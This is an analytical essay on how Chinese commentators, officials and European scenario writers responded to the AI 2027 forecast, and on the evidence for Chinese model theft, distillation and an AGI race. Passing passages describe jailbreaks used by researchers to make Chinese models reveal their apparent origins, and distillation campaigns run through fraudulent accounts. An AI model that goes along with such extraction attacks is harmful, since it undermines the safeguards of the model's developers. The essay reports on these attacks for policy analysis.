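The discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, had about 160 times as many views as the three other items with known view counts combined. It drew at least 36 answers within three days. Many users seem to have read the English original, since they also referred to people like Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Aschenbrenner.

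Users repeatedly objected that the scenario was biased against China and cast it as the antagonist. One claimed that Chinese immigrants made up 28 percent of OpenAI and asked why the company's former employees hated China. In one of the more detailed answers, Hu Yiming described the scenario as part of an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI, a reference to the American project that built the atomic bomb. He criticised the scenario's treatment of China, especially on semiconductor controls, and warned against developing AGI behind closed doors.

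Other users called the scenario "semi-science fiction" and suspected that its predictions were meant to influence American policy. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already denied this in their footnote about self-fulfilling prophecies. One user, however, took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true.

A few users wanted the Chinese government to "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the United States. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks also urge action against Taiwan. These comments are the closest thing in the study to the reaction that critics fear, but they are weak evidence because the study does not report what the users thought beforehand. People who want a tougher policy on Taiwan can also say so in response to almost any American text about China.

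A commenter on the study thought the theft put Chinese readers off. The commenter wrote that the phrase "stealing weights" produces a knee-jerk reaction because it makes the whole scenario sound like more "China bad" noise. The commenter added that it offends people who take pride in their technology industry, so they never reach the broader point about the two countries. The commenter would have preferred a story in which Chinese companies compete by building good models of their own.

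That is close to the stronger China that Harms expected. Chinese readers might receive such a story better, but it could alarm American officials more. They can guard against theft by improving security, but they have no comparable answer to a rival that does its own research. A scenario writer may not be able to reassure both audiences.

The study supports only limited conclusions about Chinese opinion. Its nine items come from a few days, and most of them reached few people. The items are not independent, because several repeat the same mistake of calling the 71-page scenario 76 pages long. The study also does not compare Chinese coverage with American coverage, which one commenter suggested doing. Without that comparison, it is difficult to know how much any short summary would leave out.

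A columnist in Taiwan's *Business Weekly* summarised Kokotajlo's forecast on April 24, warned that racing to outpace competitors could lead to serious alignment failures, and posted the text under the study. Although mainland censors had no say over the column, it mentions American limits on chip exports but not stolen weights or a Chinese rival.

### Reading the censors

The website of *AI 2027* was reachable in China without special software, even though one ending includes a coup against the Communist Party. According to the study, this continued access could mean that Chinese leaders did not yet regard AGI as a matter of national security. If they did, they would probably block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of discussion at home and issue approved messages about China's ambitions.

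The authors could not tell whether New Intelligence Era's writer had been cautious, an editor had intervened or an official had given an order. They thought self-censorship was the most likely explanation for most of the sanitised posts. They noted that Chinese censors worry most about content that could mobilise large numbers of people, which an English website with a small Chinese readership is unlikely to do.

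One commenter objected that China's internet filter blocks sites on a list and can take months to add even a popular new site, so the censors may not have noticed this one. Another suggested that sophisticated censors might distinguish predicting an event from advocating it, and might want officials to read a warning about a catastrophe that would also destroy China. A third pointed out that the Party could be fully aware of AGI's importance and keep its strategy off the public internet.

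These objections matter because evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 30 percent confident that Beijing has woken up to AGI. The analyst expects an obscure site to remain reachable 95 percent of the time if Beijing has not woken up, and 85 percent of the time if it has. Finding the site open should then lower the analyst's confidence only to about 28 percent. A sudden block on many sites about AGI would be more informative, because it is harder to explain by neglect.

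### Official replies to accusations of theft

On April 23, 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale. When a reporter asked about this the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*). He urged the United States to stop trying to contain Chinese technology and to choose scientific exchange. China's embassy in Washington objected to the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property (Michigan Public, 2026).

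The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It pointed to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models, presumably because copying would take longer. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

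CSET's translators noticed that the ministry denies distilling American models while describing distillation as widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but they are awkward together because a company that hasn't distilled American models doesn't need to defend itself by saying the practice is common.

In September, American intelligence agencies published a joint advisory repeating the charge of model theft. Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter that Washington was politicising.

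All these statements concern distillation by companies and do not respond to *AI 2027*. But officials and Zhihu users both object to the implication that China cannot innovate. The July statement says that innovation belongs to no single country and praises years of basic research by Chinese companies. A scenario in which China falls behind and has to steal raises a point that the Chinese government already disputes publicly.

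Beijing remained open to talks after being accused. Three weeks after the April accusation, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. In the July statement, the Commerce Ministry threatened to take "all measures necessary" but also asked for more dialogue with the United States on AI. These events do not fit the claim that theft narratives prevent diplomacy. Critics may still be right that such narratives damage trust, since the talks might have gone further without the accusations.

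Chinese officials sound more worried in private. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that officials fear the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos as a cyberweapon against China. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The officials reportedly also resent being refused access to it even for ordinary purposes, and were preparing possible sanctions in case Washington acted first. Penalties against Anthropic would be largely symbolic, because the company does not operate in China.

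These fears resemble part of *AI 2027* more closely than the public replies do, because Chinese leaders in the scenario also face a closed American model with military uses. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Mythos, a closed American model, alarmed officials in Beijing without any influence from fiction. The report does not suggest that they want to steal it.

### Chinese commentary on Anthropic and distillation

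The state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded to Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). It called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it appeared during Trump's visit to Beijing. It also accused Anthropic of disguising lobbying as research to belittle Chinese companies, get Washington to restrict them and win more business abroad.

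Most of the newspaper's evidence concerns money. It cited Anthropic's advertisements for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000. It also cited a comparison in which generating 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models produce) costs two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. On this view, Anthropic is asking its government to get rid of cheaper competitors.

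The newspaper explicitly sets aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals. It disputes neither the fraudulent accounts nor the warnings about surveillance and military use, and a company with a commercial motive can still be telling the truth. Of Anthropic's two scenarios, the newspaper describes the one the company wants to avoid as a future in which China and the United States are on roughly equal footing. That is supposed to alarm American readers, but a Chinese reader may wonder why equality is a bad outcome.

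*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published by the AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes distillation as an established method that American academics have also used. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were both trained on data produced with OpenAI's GPT models. The piece asks why the same practice becomes theft when a Chinese company does it.

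The Fudan piece calls the result "pan-securitization", meaning that Washington treats more and more technical and commercial questions as security threats. Western critics who use securitisation theory make a similar complaint, but they usually hold both governments responsible for the language of threat, whereas the Fudan piece blames Washington.

The piece also argues that distillation cannot explain China's progress. A company can use another model's outputs to improve its own model on particular tasks, but those outputs do not reveal how the other model's network is built or how to run it cheaply. DeepSeek has published its own methods for reducing the cost of processing long texts. Developers have derived more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama, according to the Fudan count.

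This shows that Chinese companies do original work, which most serious accusers don't deny. But a company can design an efficient network and also train it on a competitor's outputs, and popularity with developers is weak evidence of where a model's abilities came from. The argument is more effective against a story in which all of China's AI is stolen. Even *AI 2027* doesn't go that far, because DeepCent is fairly close behind OpenBrain before the theft.

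A second piece from the same centre, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), discusses Anthropic's paper along with American bills and memoranda. It finds the same "binary logic" in all of them: the United States either stays dominant or lets China catch up. It notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead". Anthropic also wants to negotiate from strength. The Fudan scholars see in that position an ambition to write the rules, since Bessent also spoke of putting American values into AI models and spreading them to the world.

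They are nonetheless optimistic about talks. They think both governments have reason to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which is easier to discuss than limits on the governments themselves. The previous round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, was not followed up after Trump returned to office, so meeting again counts as progress. They expect chips to be the practical test of each side's sincerity.

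Their account of chip sales also shows why goodwill may not be enough. The United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips each. But American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and backdoors. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May.

Plan A would have to overcome the same suspicion on a much larger scale. A government that distrusts chips tested on American soil would want to examine the plan's monitoring equipment thoroughly. But unlike the one-sided American testing rule, Plan A would have each country inspect the other.

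### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Chinese officials often respond to the race framing by talking about openness. In June 2026, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Xi Jinping expanded on these themes in July, at his first appearance at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai.

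*Kimi and Xi*, from the American China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, discusses Xi's speech in detail. Xi began with the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 American meeting that gave the field of AI its name. Irene Zhang, a ChinaTalk writer, read this as something of an olive branch to the United States. Xi then praised open source and stressed inclusiveness and the variety of world cultures, which Zhang thought was meant for developing countries. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

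China urges its companies to give their AI away, which a country that wants to hoard a decisive weapon would not usually do. The General Secretary in "China Wakes Up" behaves very differently. ChinaTalk reads Chinese policy documents as treating AI as a normal technology, something like the internet, which a country should spread widely and protect with good cybersecurity. That reading fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China is not racing to AGI.

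A speech to foreign guests is still a poor guide to what a government will do under pressure. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, compared this one with Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as a champion of open trade. Within weeks, he said, China was using economic coercion against South Korea over an American missile defence system. He thought Beijing might lose its enthusiasm for openness as soon as a Chinese model proved as dangerous as Mythos.

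The ChinaTalk writers also disagreed about whom Xi was addressing. Lily Ottinger thought he was reassuring Chinese researchers, who might fear a crackdown like the one on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Aqib Zakaria thought Xi was warning companies that would prefer to keep their models closed. Zhang did not think Xi had gone as far as calling closed models bad.

Xi closed with an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes, which leaves room for a change of course. Zhang traced the saying to a record of debates held around 81 BC about how far the state should control the salt and iron industries. She saw a parallel with AI, which private companies dominate in China today.

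She has also written a scenario in which officials learn that a Chinese company has built a model that is exceptionally good at cyberattacks. They keep the full version for the government, partly nationalise the company and let it release only a weakened model. Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each put the chance of this at 15 percent. Zakaria doubted that regulators would recognise such a model in time, while Zhang suspected that regulators were in closer contact with the companies than the written rules imply.

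The scenario ends up close to "China Wakes Up", with Beijing centralising AI for its own security, but the cause is a Chinese breakthrough rather than theft. A writer can therefore warn that China might nationalise AI without depicting theft or suggesting that Chinese companies can't invent.

ChinaTalk's other two scenarios have no race for stolen weights either. In one, the Chinese government keeps letting companies release more powerful models until something goes wrong. In the other, it requires testing before release and brings in ministries and private companies to prepare. That scenario is the most hopeful for anyone seeking an agreement, because a government that tests its own models has something to compare with an American counterpart.

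Xi's statements about safety are weak evidence of what researchers at Chinese AI companies believe. Ottinger visited several of these companies and thought their researchers cared deeply about open source, having learned from it themselves. She said they plan to do only what the law requires on safety because they are short of computing power. She could not tell whether they personally worried about safety or knew that the international community expected them to.

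Ottinger's impressions come from staff who build models, so they may not reflect the views of Chinese researchers who specialise in safety. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent's researchers come to suspect their model but see no way to stop. If Ottinger is right, a more likely failure is that nobody checks the model carefully, because the law doesn't require it. Better testing rules would help prevent this whether or not the two countries are racing.

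### Europe and other countries as spectators

In *AI 2027*, European leaders can demand a pause, but an American committee makes the decision. Anthropic's two scenarios also depend on US policy toward China. Jeffrey Ding, writing in ChinAI, objects that these scenarios assume a complete American system competing with a complete Chinese one, when real products mix the two. For example, Perplexity, an American search company, lets subscribers use a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

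Some Europeans object to the whole genre. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) ask what agency is left for citizens and their governments once everyone assumes that superintelligence is coming. They argue that a guess about AGI then limits every other policy choice, when AGI should be one of the outcomes that people may promote or avoid. They also think that focusing on human extinction, which almost everyone opposes, looks neutral but diverts attention from disputes about power and present-day harm.

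Loi and his colleagues criticise talk of superintelligence in general and do not discuss Chinese theft. Their objection only partly fits *AI 2027*, because its two endings depend on a human choice, though one made by very few people, none of them European.

Other Europeans have borrowed the format. *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026, credits *AI 2027* as a major inspiration and thanks Kokotajlo's team. It opens in Washington in March 2031, where six people are deciding Europe's fate while a European official down the corridor suspects that nothing she said will matter.

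*Europe 2031* explains how Europe came to be excluded from decisions about AI. In the scenario, Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States has 80 percent. A US executive order requires new frontier models to go through a classified review, so that the government can choose which partners get them first. In 2027, an open-source model as capable as Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware, just as Germany and France are proposing to allow only European AI in critical public services.

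*Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) describes a scenario in which Europe's one remaining asset is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce advanced chips. As the continent drifts towards China, the White House decides that it must control ASML. The American vice president tells the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany to hand over the company or lose access to American computing power.

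ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* describes a scenario in which the United States uses advanced AI spyware to learn European officials' insecurities and find out which of them are having affairs. The model behind the scenario's ransomware attacks is open source, so criminals don't need to steal it. From Brussels, dependence on an ally that can cut off access looks like a greater danger than Chinese theft.

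*Europe 2031* still takes the US–China race as given. Its contributors object to Europe's place in the contest and want the continent to gain bargaining power. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports that they want public and private investment "at a scale Europe has not attempted in peacetime", concentrated on areas such as energy, chips, data centres and robotics. With more data centres, Europe might be able to press the US and China for restraint, or it might join the race. The scenario doesn't show which would happen, because it depicts a Europe with nothing to bargain with.

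European critics have seen this problem. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, shares the scenario's sense of urgency and its frustration with slow European policy, but notes that it leaves the continent with three bad options: becoming an American protectorate, turning to China or fading into irrelevance. A response to *Europe 2031* on the Effective Altruism Forum also expresses sympathy for the contributors and concern about how people will read the scenario, much as Huang worried about *AI 2027*. It raises the questions of how to stop a few companies and their chief executives from accumulating extreme power, and what Europe could do about it.

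A commenter on that response to *Europe 2031* was harsher, arguing that the scenario warns Europeans they could become vassals of the United States and then proposes letting American AI companies use European resources. The commenter also asked whether a non-aligned Europe between the two powers would really be weak. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, is one reason to take that question seriously. Any treaty that restricts those chips, as Plan A would, has to deal with the machines too, so the Dutch government could matter to an agreement as well as to a race.

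Similar fears appear in a scenario from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations. In it, American and Chinese companies race to build military AI, while the European Union publicly makes moral appeals while privately begging for access. AI systems tuned in Beijing or Washington determine what Europeans see in the media. The institute treats the two powers as comparable sources of dependence, which would be unlikely in a story written for American officials.

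Eric Orlowski, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, begins his response to *Europe 2031* by dividing the world into rule-makers and rule-takers. The United States has its technology companies and capital, China has industrial scale and state coordination, and the European Union has counted on its regulations and large market to make it the third rule-maker. *Europe 2031* casts doubt on the European Union's place in that group. If the European Union can't influence the rules, smaller countries without such a large market have even less to gain from a contest between the United States and China.

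The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has published five scenarios for AI rather than committing to a single one. In Plateau, progress slows, and Europe does well by adapting small, cheap models to local languages and needs. In Big AI, a few companies dominate the market. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, countries cooperate, and in Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement.

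CFG warns that a government which bets heavily on one of these futures will be unprepared for the others, so it proposed twenty policies intended to help Europe in all five. Five separate scenarios lack the momentum of a single story, but they let readers consider the race and the agreement as separate possibilities, without having to go through the first to reach the second.

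## Whether China is stealing models and racing to superintelligence

Critics say that scenarios built on model theft presume that China is stealing models and racing to superintelligence. This criticism is weaker if China really is doing both. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders order the theft because they have decided to catch up, and the stolen model keeps them close to the United States. Public evidence suggests that Chinese companies have very probably copied American models on a large scale, though mostly by distillation. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does.

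### Secrets, outputs and weights

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists what a thief could take from an AI company: a finished model's weights, algorithmic secrets, training data and chip designs. Helen Toner is interim head of CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She calls the weights the companies' "crown jewels". A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, so copying them out is difficult but possible.

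The best-documented theft with a Chinese connection involved none of these files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, took large volumes of confidential information from Google while working there in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. He had boasted of his experience with Google's computing platform, adding that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". But stolen chip designs are of limited use to anyone who can't get the chips made in a leading factory, and most of those factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan.

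Mahmood (2026) writes in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but Toner's account of the case doesn't mention any. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and wants Washington to "go on offense" against what he regards as a single state-backed campaign. An aviation case is a firmer precedent for his view. Between about 2013 and 2018, a Chinese intelligence officer named Yanjun Xu recruited insiders at aviation companies to copy engine designs and coordinated hacking attempts on related firms. A federal jury convicted him in 2021. The theft in *AI 2027*, which uses an insider's credentials, follows a similar pattern.

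Distillation gives the copier less than either kind of theft can. Toner says a developer cannot use it to steal a whole model. It mainly supplies training data, which lets the developer shorten or skip some stages of building its own model. She also says public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, and she doubts it is the main reason they keep up. Its legal status is also less clear. Distilling a competitor's model breaks the terms that customers accept, but whether it also counts as stealing a trade secret is debatable.

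### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
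| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1 percent of the total. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

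Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of text by the standards of AI training. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. The copied text could still matter a great deal, because developers use small amounts of carefully chosen text late in training to teach a model particular skills. But a company would need more than this text to build the model in the first place.

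The White House made its own accusation on April 23. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The memo names no companies, according to Defense One (2026). Kratsios also doubted the quality of the copies, warning foreign developers that they were building on "fragile foundations".

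Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the culprits as "China-backed". This is a stronger claim than the memo's, which gives only a location, since a company can be based in China without acting for the government. Anthropic likewise blamed companies. Neither document describes China's leaders ordering a theft, as they do in *AI 2027*. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026), a senior State Department official did tell Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, but that does not show that the state helped the company copy anything.

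The numbers have grown since. Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). By September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges. Some of this increase may come from better detection.

Google and OpenAI have reported campaigns similar to those Anthropic described. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to test Chinese models for signs of foreign origin. Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A model can learn such answers from chatbot transcripts on the open internet, so they are suggestive but not conclusive.

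In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reported better evidence from unnamed people close to the Chinese companies. They said American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the next flagship model from Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, and had slowed Moonshot. One said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot says the improvements in its Kimi K3 came from its own changes to the model's design. If the sources are right, losing access to American models' outputs hurts Chinese developers, but not enough to stop them. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

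### No confirmed theft of a frontier model

Toner told senators that thieves had already taken trade secrets from leading AI companies, and gave three examples. One was the Ding case. In another, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and extracted details of how the company develops its technology. In the third, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. She did not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breach to China, and none of the three cases involved a frontier model's weights.

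Mahmood had good reason to cite a stolen model if he knew of one. Instead, he reports that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, and that researchers at one American company joke that their company is the leading Chinese AI lab because China is probably spying on everything it does. Both reports come from another organisation's interviews. As of April 2026, two people who had looked for the worst cases, one of them a committed hawk, could not point to any publicly confirmed state theft of a frontier model's weights. The main American accusations since then, against Alibaba and Moonshot, have concerned distillation and chips.

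This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a competent spy leaves no trace and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it. Mahmood cites reports that AI companies have discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. He also notes that OpenAI has described attempts by a Chinese group, SweetSpecter, to get into its systems with deceptive emails since at least 2024. Nobody outside the American AI companies can say how often Chinese hackers succeed.

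A test of Kimi K3 helps show why the difference between distillation and theft matters. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. In July, British and American government testers found that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If Moonshot did distil Fable, it did not get Fable's full cyber capabilities, which would most interest an army. A company that sees only a model's answers cannot easily copy abilities that safeguards block, whereas a thief with the weights would have those abilities too.

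The evidence therefore supports part of the scenario writers' premise. Chinese developers do take from American ones through distillation, and Chinese intelligence has recruited insiders in other industries. But *AI 2027* depends on a government stealing the weights of the best American model, which remains a forecast. The wish to sell cheaper products can also explain distillation without a race to superintelligence.

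### A Manhattan Project without a rival

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. The commission had documented China's wish to lead the world in AI, and Lovely did not dispute it, but a country can want to lead in AI without wanting superintelligence. China's 2017 plan to lead by 2030 includes goals for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, along with laws and ethical norms. Lovely thought the government was planning for industrial growth.

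Lovely argued that the commission had recommended a wartime effort without showing that China was racing, though he did not claim that it wasn't. He compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

A reader objected that a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, and that if Beijing had decided to race, it would have done so recently. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. But he had also found basic mistakes in its report, including repeated references to a product called "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. A commission that careless might have missed good evidence if there was any, so its failure to find any supports his case less than he suggests. His narrower point still stands, since the people calling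 for a race had the burden of proof and did not meet it.

Sixteen months later, the same commission published a paper by one of its own analysts that gives a different account of China. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) writes that American companies are betting on a few enormous models, while China has organised itself around open development and rapid use of AI across its economy. In August 2025, China's cabinet made widespread adoption the organising principle of its AI policy. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has settled for it because it lacks chips.

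Her paper also explains how an American could mistakenly read a race into Chinese documents. The Chinese term that translators often render as "artificial general intelligence" can equally mean "general AI", or systems useful for many kinds of work. Chinese documents use it without implying that such systems match human intelligence. The commission's definition of AGI, by contrast, requires a system to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

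A similar confusion appears in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), an article from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. It calls Zhipu and Moonshot "superintelligence" developers, then explains that it uses the word to mean AI. Someone who read only the first few words would conclude that the race to superintelligence was already under way.

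American intelligence agencies made a firmer claim in their 2025 threat assessment, which Just Security quotes. They concluded that China almost certainly has a strategy to become "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". But a country can win influence by selling good, cheap models to everyone else. The assessment therefore supports the view that China is competing hard, but gives no evidence either way on whether it is racing to superintelligence.

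### What Chinese developers say they want

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference that July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese developers define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text because it thinks AGI requires them.

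This complicates the claim that China is uninterested in AGI. Some Chinese companies are plainly trying to build AI that can do human work, which is close to what Aschenbrenner means by AGI. But the visitors did not hear the rest of the American story, in which AGI automates its own improvement and whoever gets there first cannot be caught. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and wrote part of the report, thinks that by committing to openness, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

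The developers had reasons to sound unthreatening. They most often asked for the United States to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, and people asking for that are unlikely to talk about winning a race. Graylin has also long advocated cooperation. But the visitors also brought back bad news, reporting that Chinese developers give little priority to the danger of losing control of AI. Developers who don't expect to lose control of AI probably don't expect an intelligence explosion either, which makes a frantic race less likely but leaves nobody prepared if one starts.

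### Chips and months

Chinese companies lack the chips to race on equal terms, whatever China's leaders want. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. These were the largest American and Chinese training runs that year for which she gives figures.

*AI 2027* may even have overestimated China's resources. In the scenario, all of China has half as much compute as OpenBrain by August 2027. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. The estimate excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which have been important to them. Moonshot, for instance, prefers overseas providers.

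Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, operators of certain foreign data centres need a licence to give Chinese companies access to advanced computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA reports that some existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain permission, and that officials will decide case by case. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to a source in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Its Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

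Domestic chips are an uncertain substitute. People at the conference in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei tries to make up for this by linking as many as 8,192 of its chips into one machine. Paul Triolo, a consultant who examined the machine there, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

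A shortage of chips limits how well China could race, but it isn't evidence of whether China wants to. It also reduces the value of a stolen model, as it does for DeepCent after Agent-2 is stolen. A real thief with fewer chips than DeepCent would gain even less.

Chinese models have nonetheless stayed close. Just Security reports that they trailed American ones by about seven months on average from 2023, and Mahmood says the pattern continued to April 2026. *AI 2027* forecast the gap well, putting DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, before any theft. These averages cover only models that companies have announced, and the true gap may be wider if American developers have stronger ones in-house, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

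Mahmood thinks a lag this steady points to distillation, because each American release would start a new cycle of copying that takes a few months. That is possible, but Chinese researchers also read American papers, hire people with American experience and make discoveries of their own. Companies that learned from their rivals in these ways would also trail by a fairly regular interval.

The new restrictions could widen the gap by slowing releases, even if each new Chinese model is as close to the frontier at release as it is now. Suppose a company releases a model every *T* months, and each is *d* months behind the frontier at release. The model falls further behind until its successor arrives, so the average lag is *d* + *T*/2. If *d* is 4 and *T* is 6, the average lag is seven months. If *T* rises to 12, the average lag rises to ten months.

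### Giving the model away

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and American companies download them. This fits the scenario worse than any other fact about Chinese AI. In the scenario, DeepCent has to keep its best model secret because the plot depends on each government fearing what the other has. A government that had risked war to steal a model would be very unlikely to let a company publish an improved version a few months later.

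A less flattering explanation for this openness is commercial. A company that is seven months behind gives up little by publishing, because its leading competitors already have something better, and publishing attracts users and pushes down those competitors' prices. Graylin found that selling access to text models brings in little money within China, so developers increasingly depend on customers abroad. He concluded that commerce drove this openness more than politics did. If he is right, companies might stop publishing once they had something worth keeping private.

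In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were discussing restrictions on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including some unreleased ones. But company leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. He suggests that the companies did not yet know of the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that it was narrower than a general end to open release.

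ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks what would happen if a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Jordan Schneider put the chance that the company would publish the model at 20 percent, Lily Ottinger at 35 and Aqib Zakaria at 45. Schneider argues that the benefits of openness, such as good publicity, are spread thinly across the Chinese government, while the dangers fall on a security apparatus that doesn't want to share hacking tools with its enemies. Irene Zhang thought the state would most likely keep the model to itself. She notes that China has hidden strategic projects before, including its early work on nuclear weapons, and that a model would be easier to conceal than a factory.

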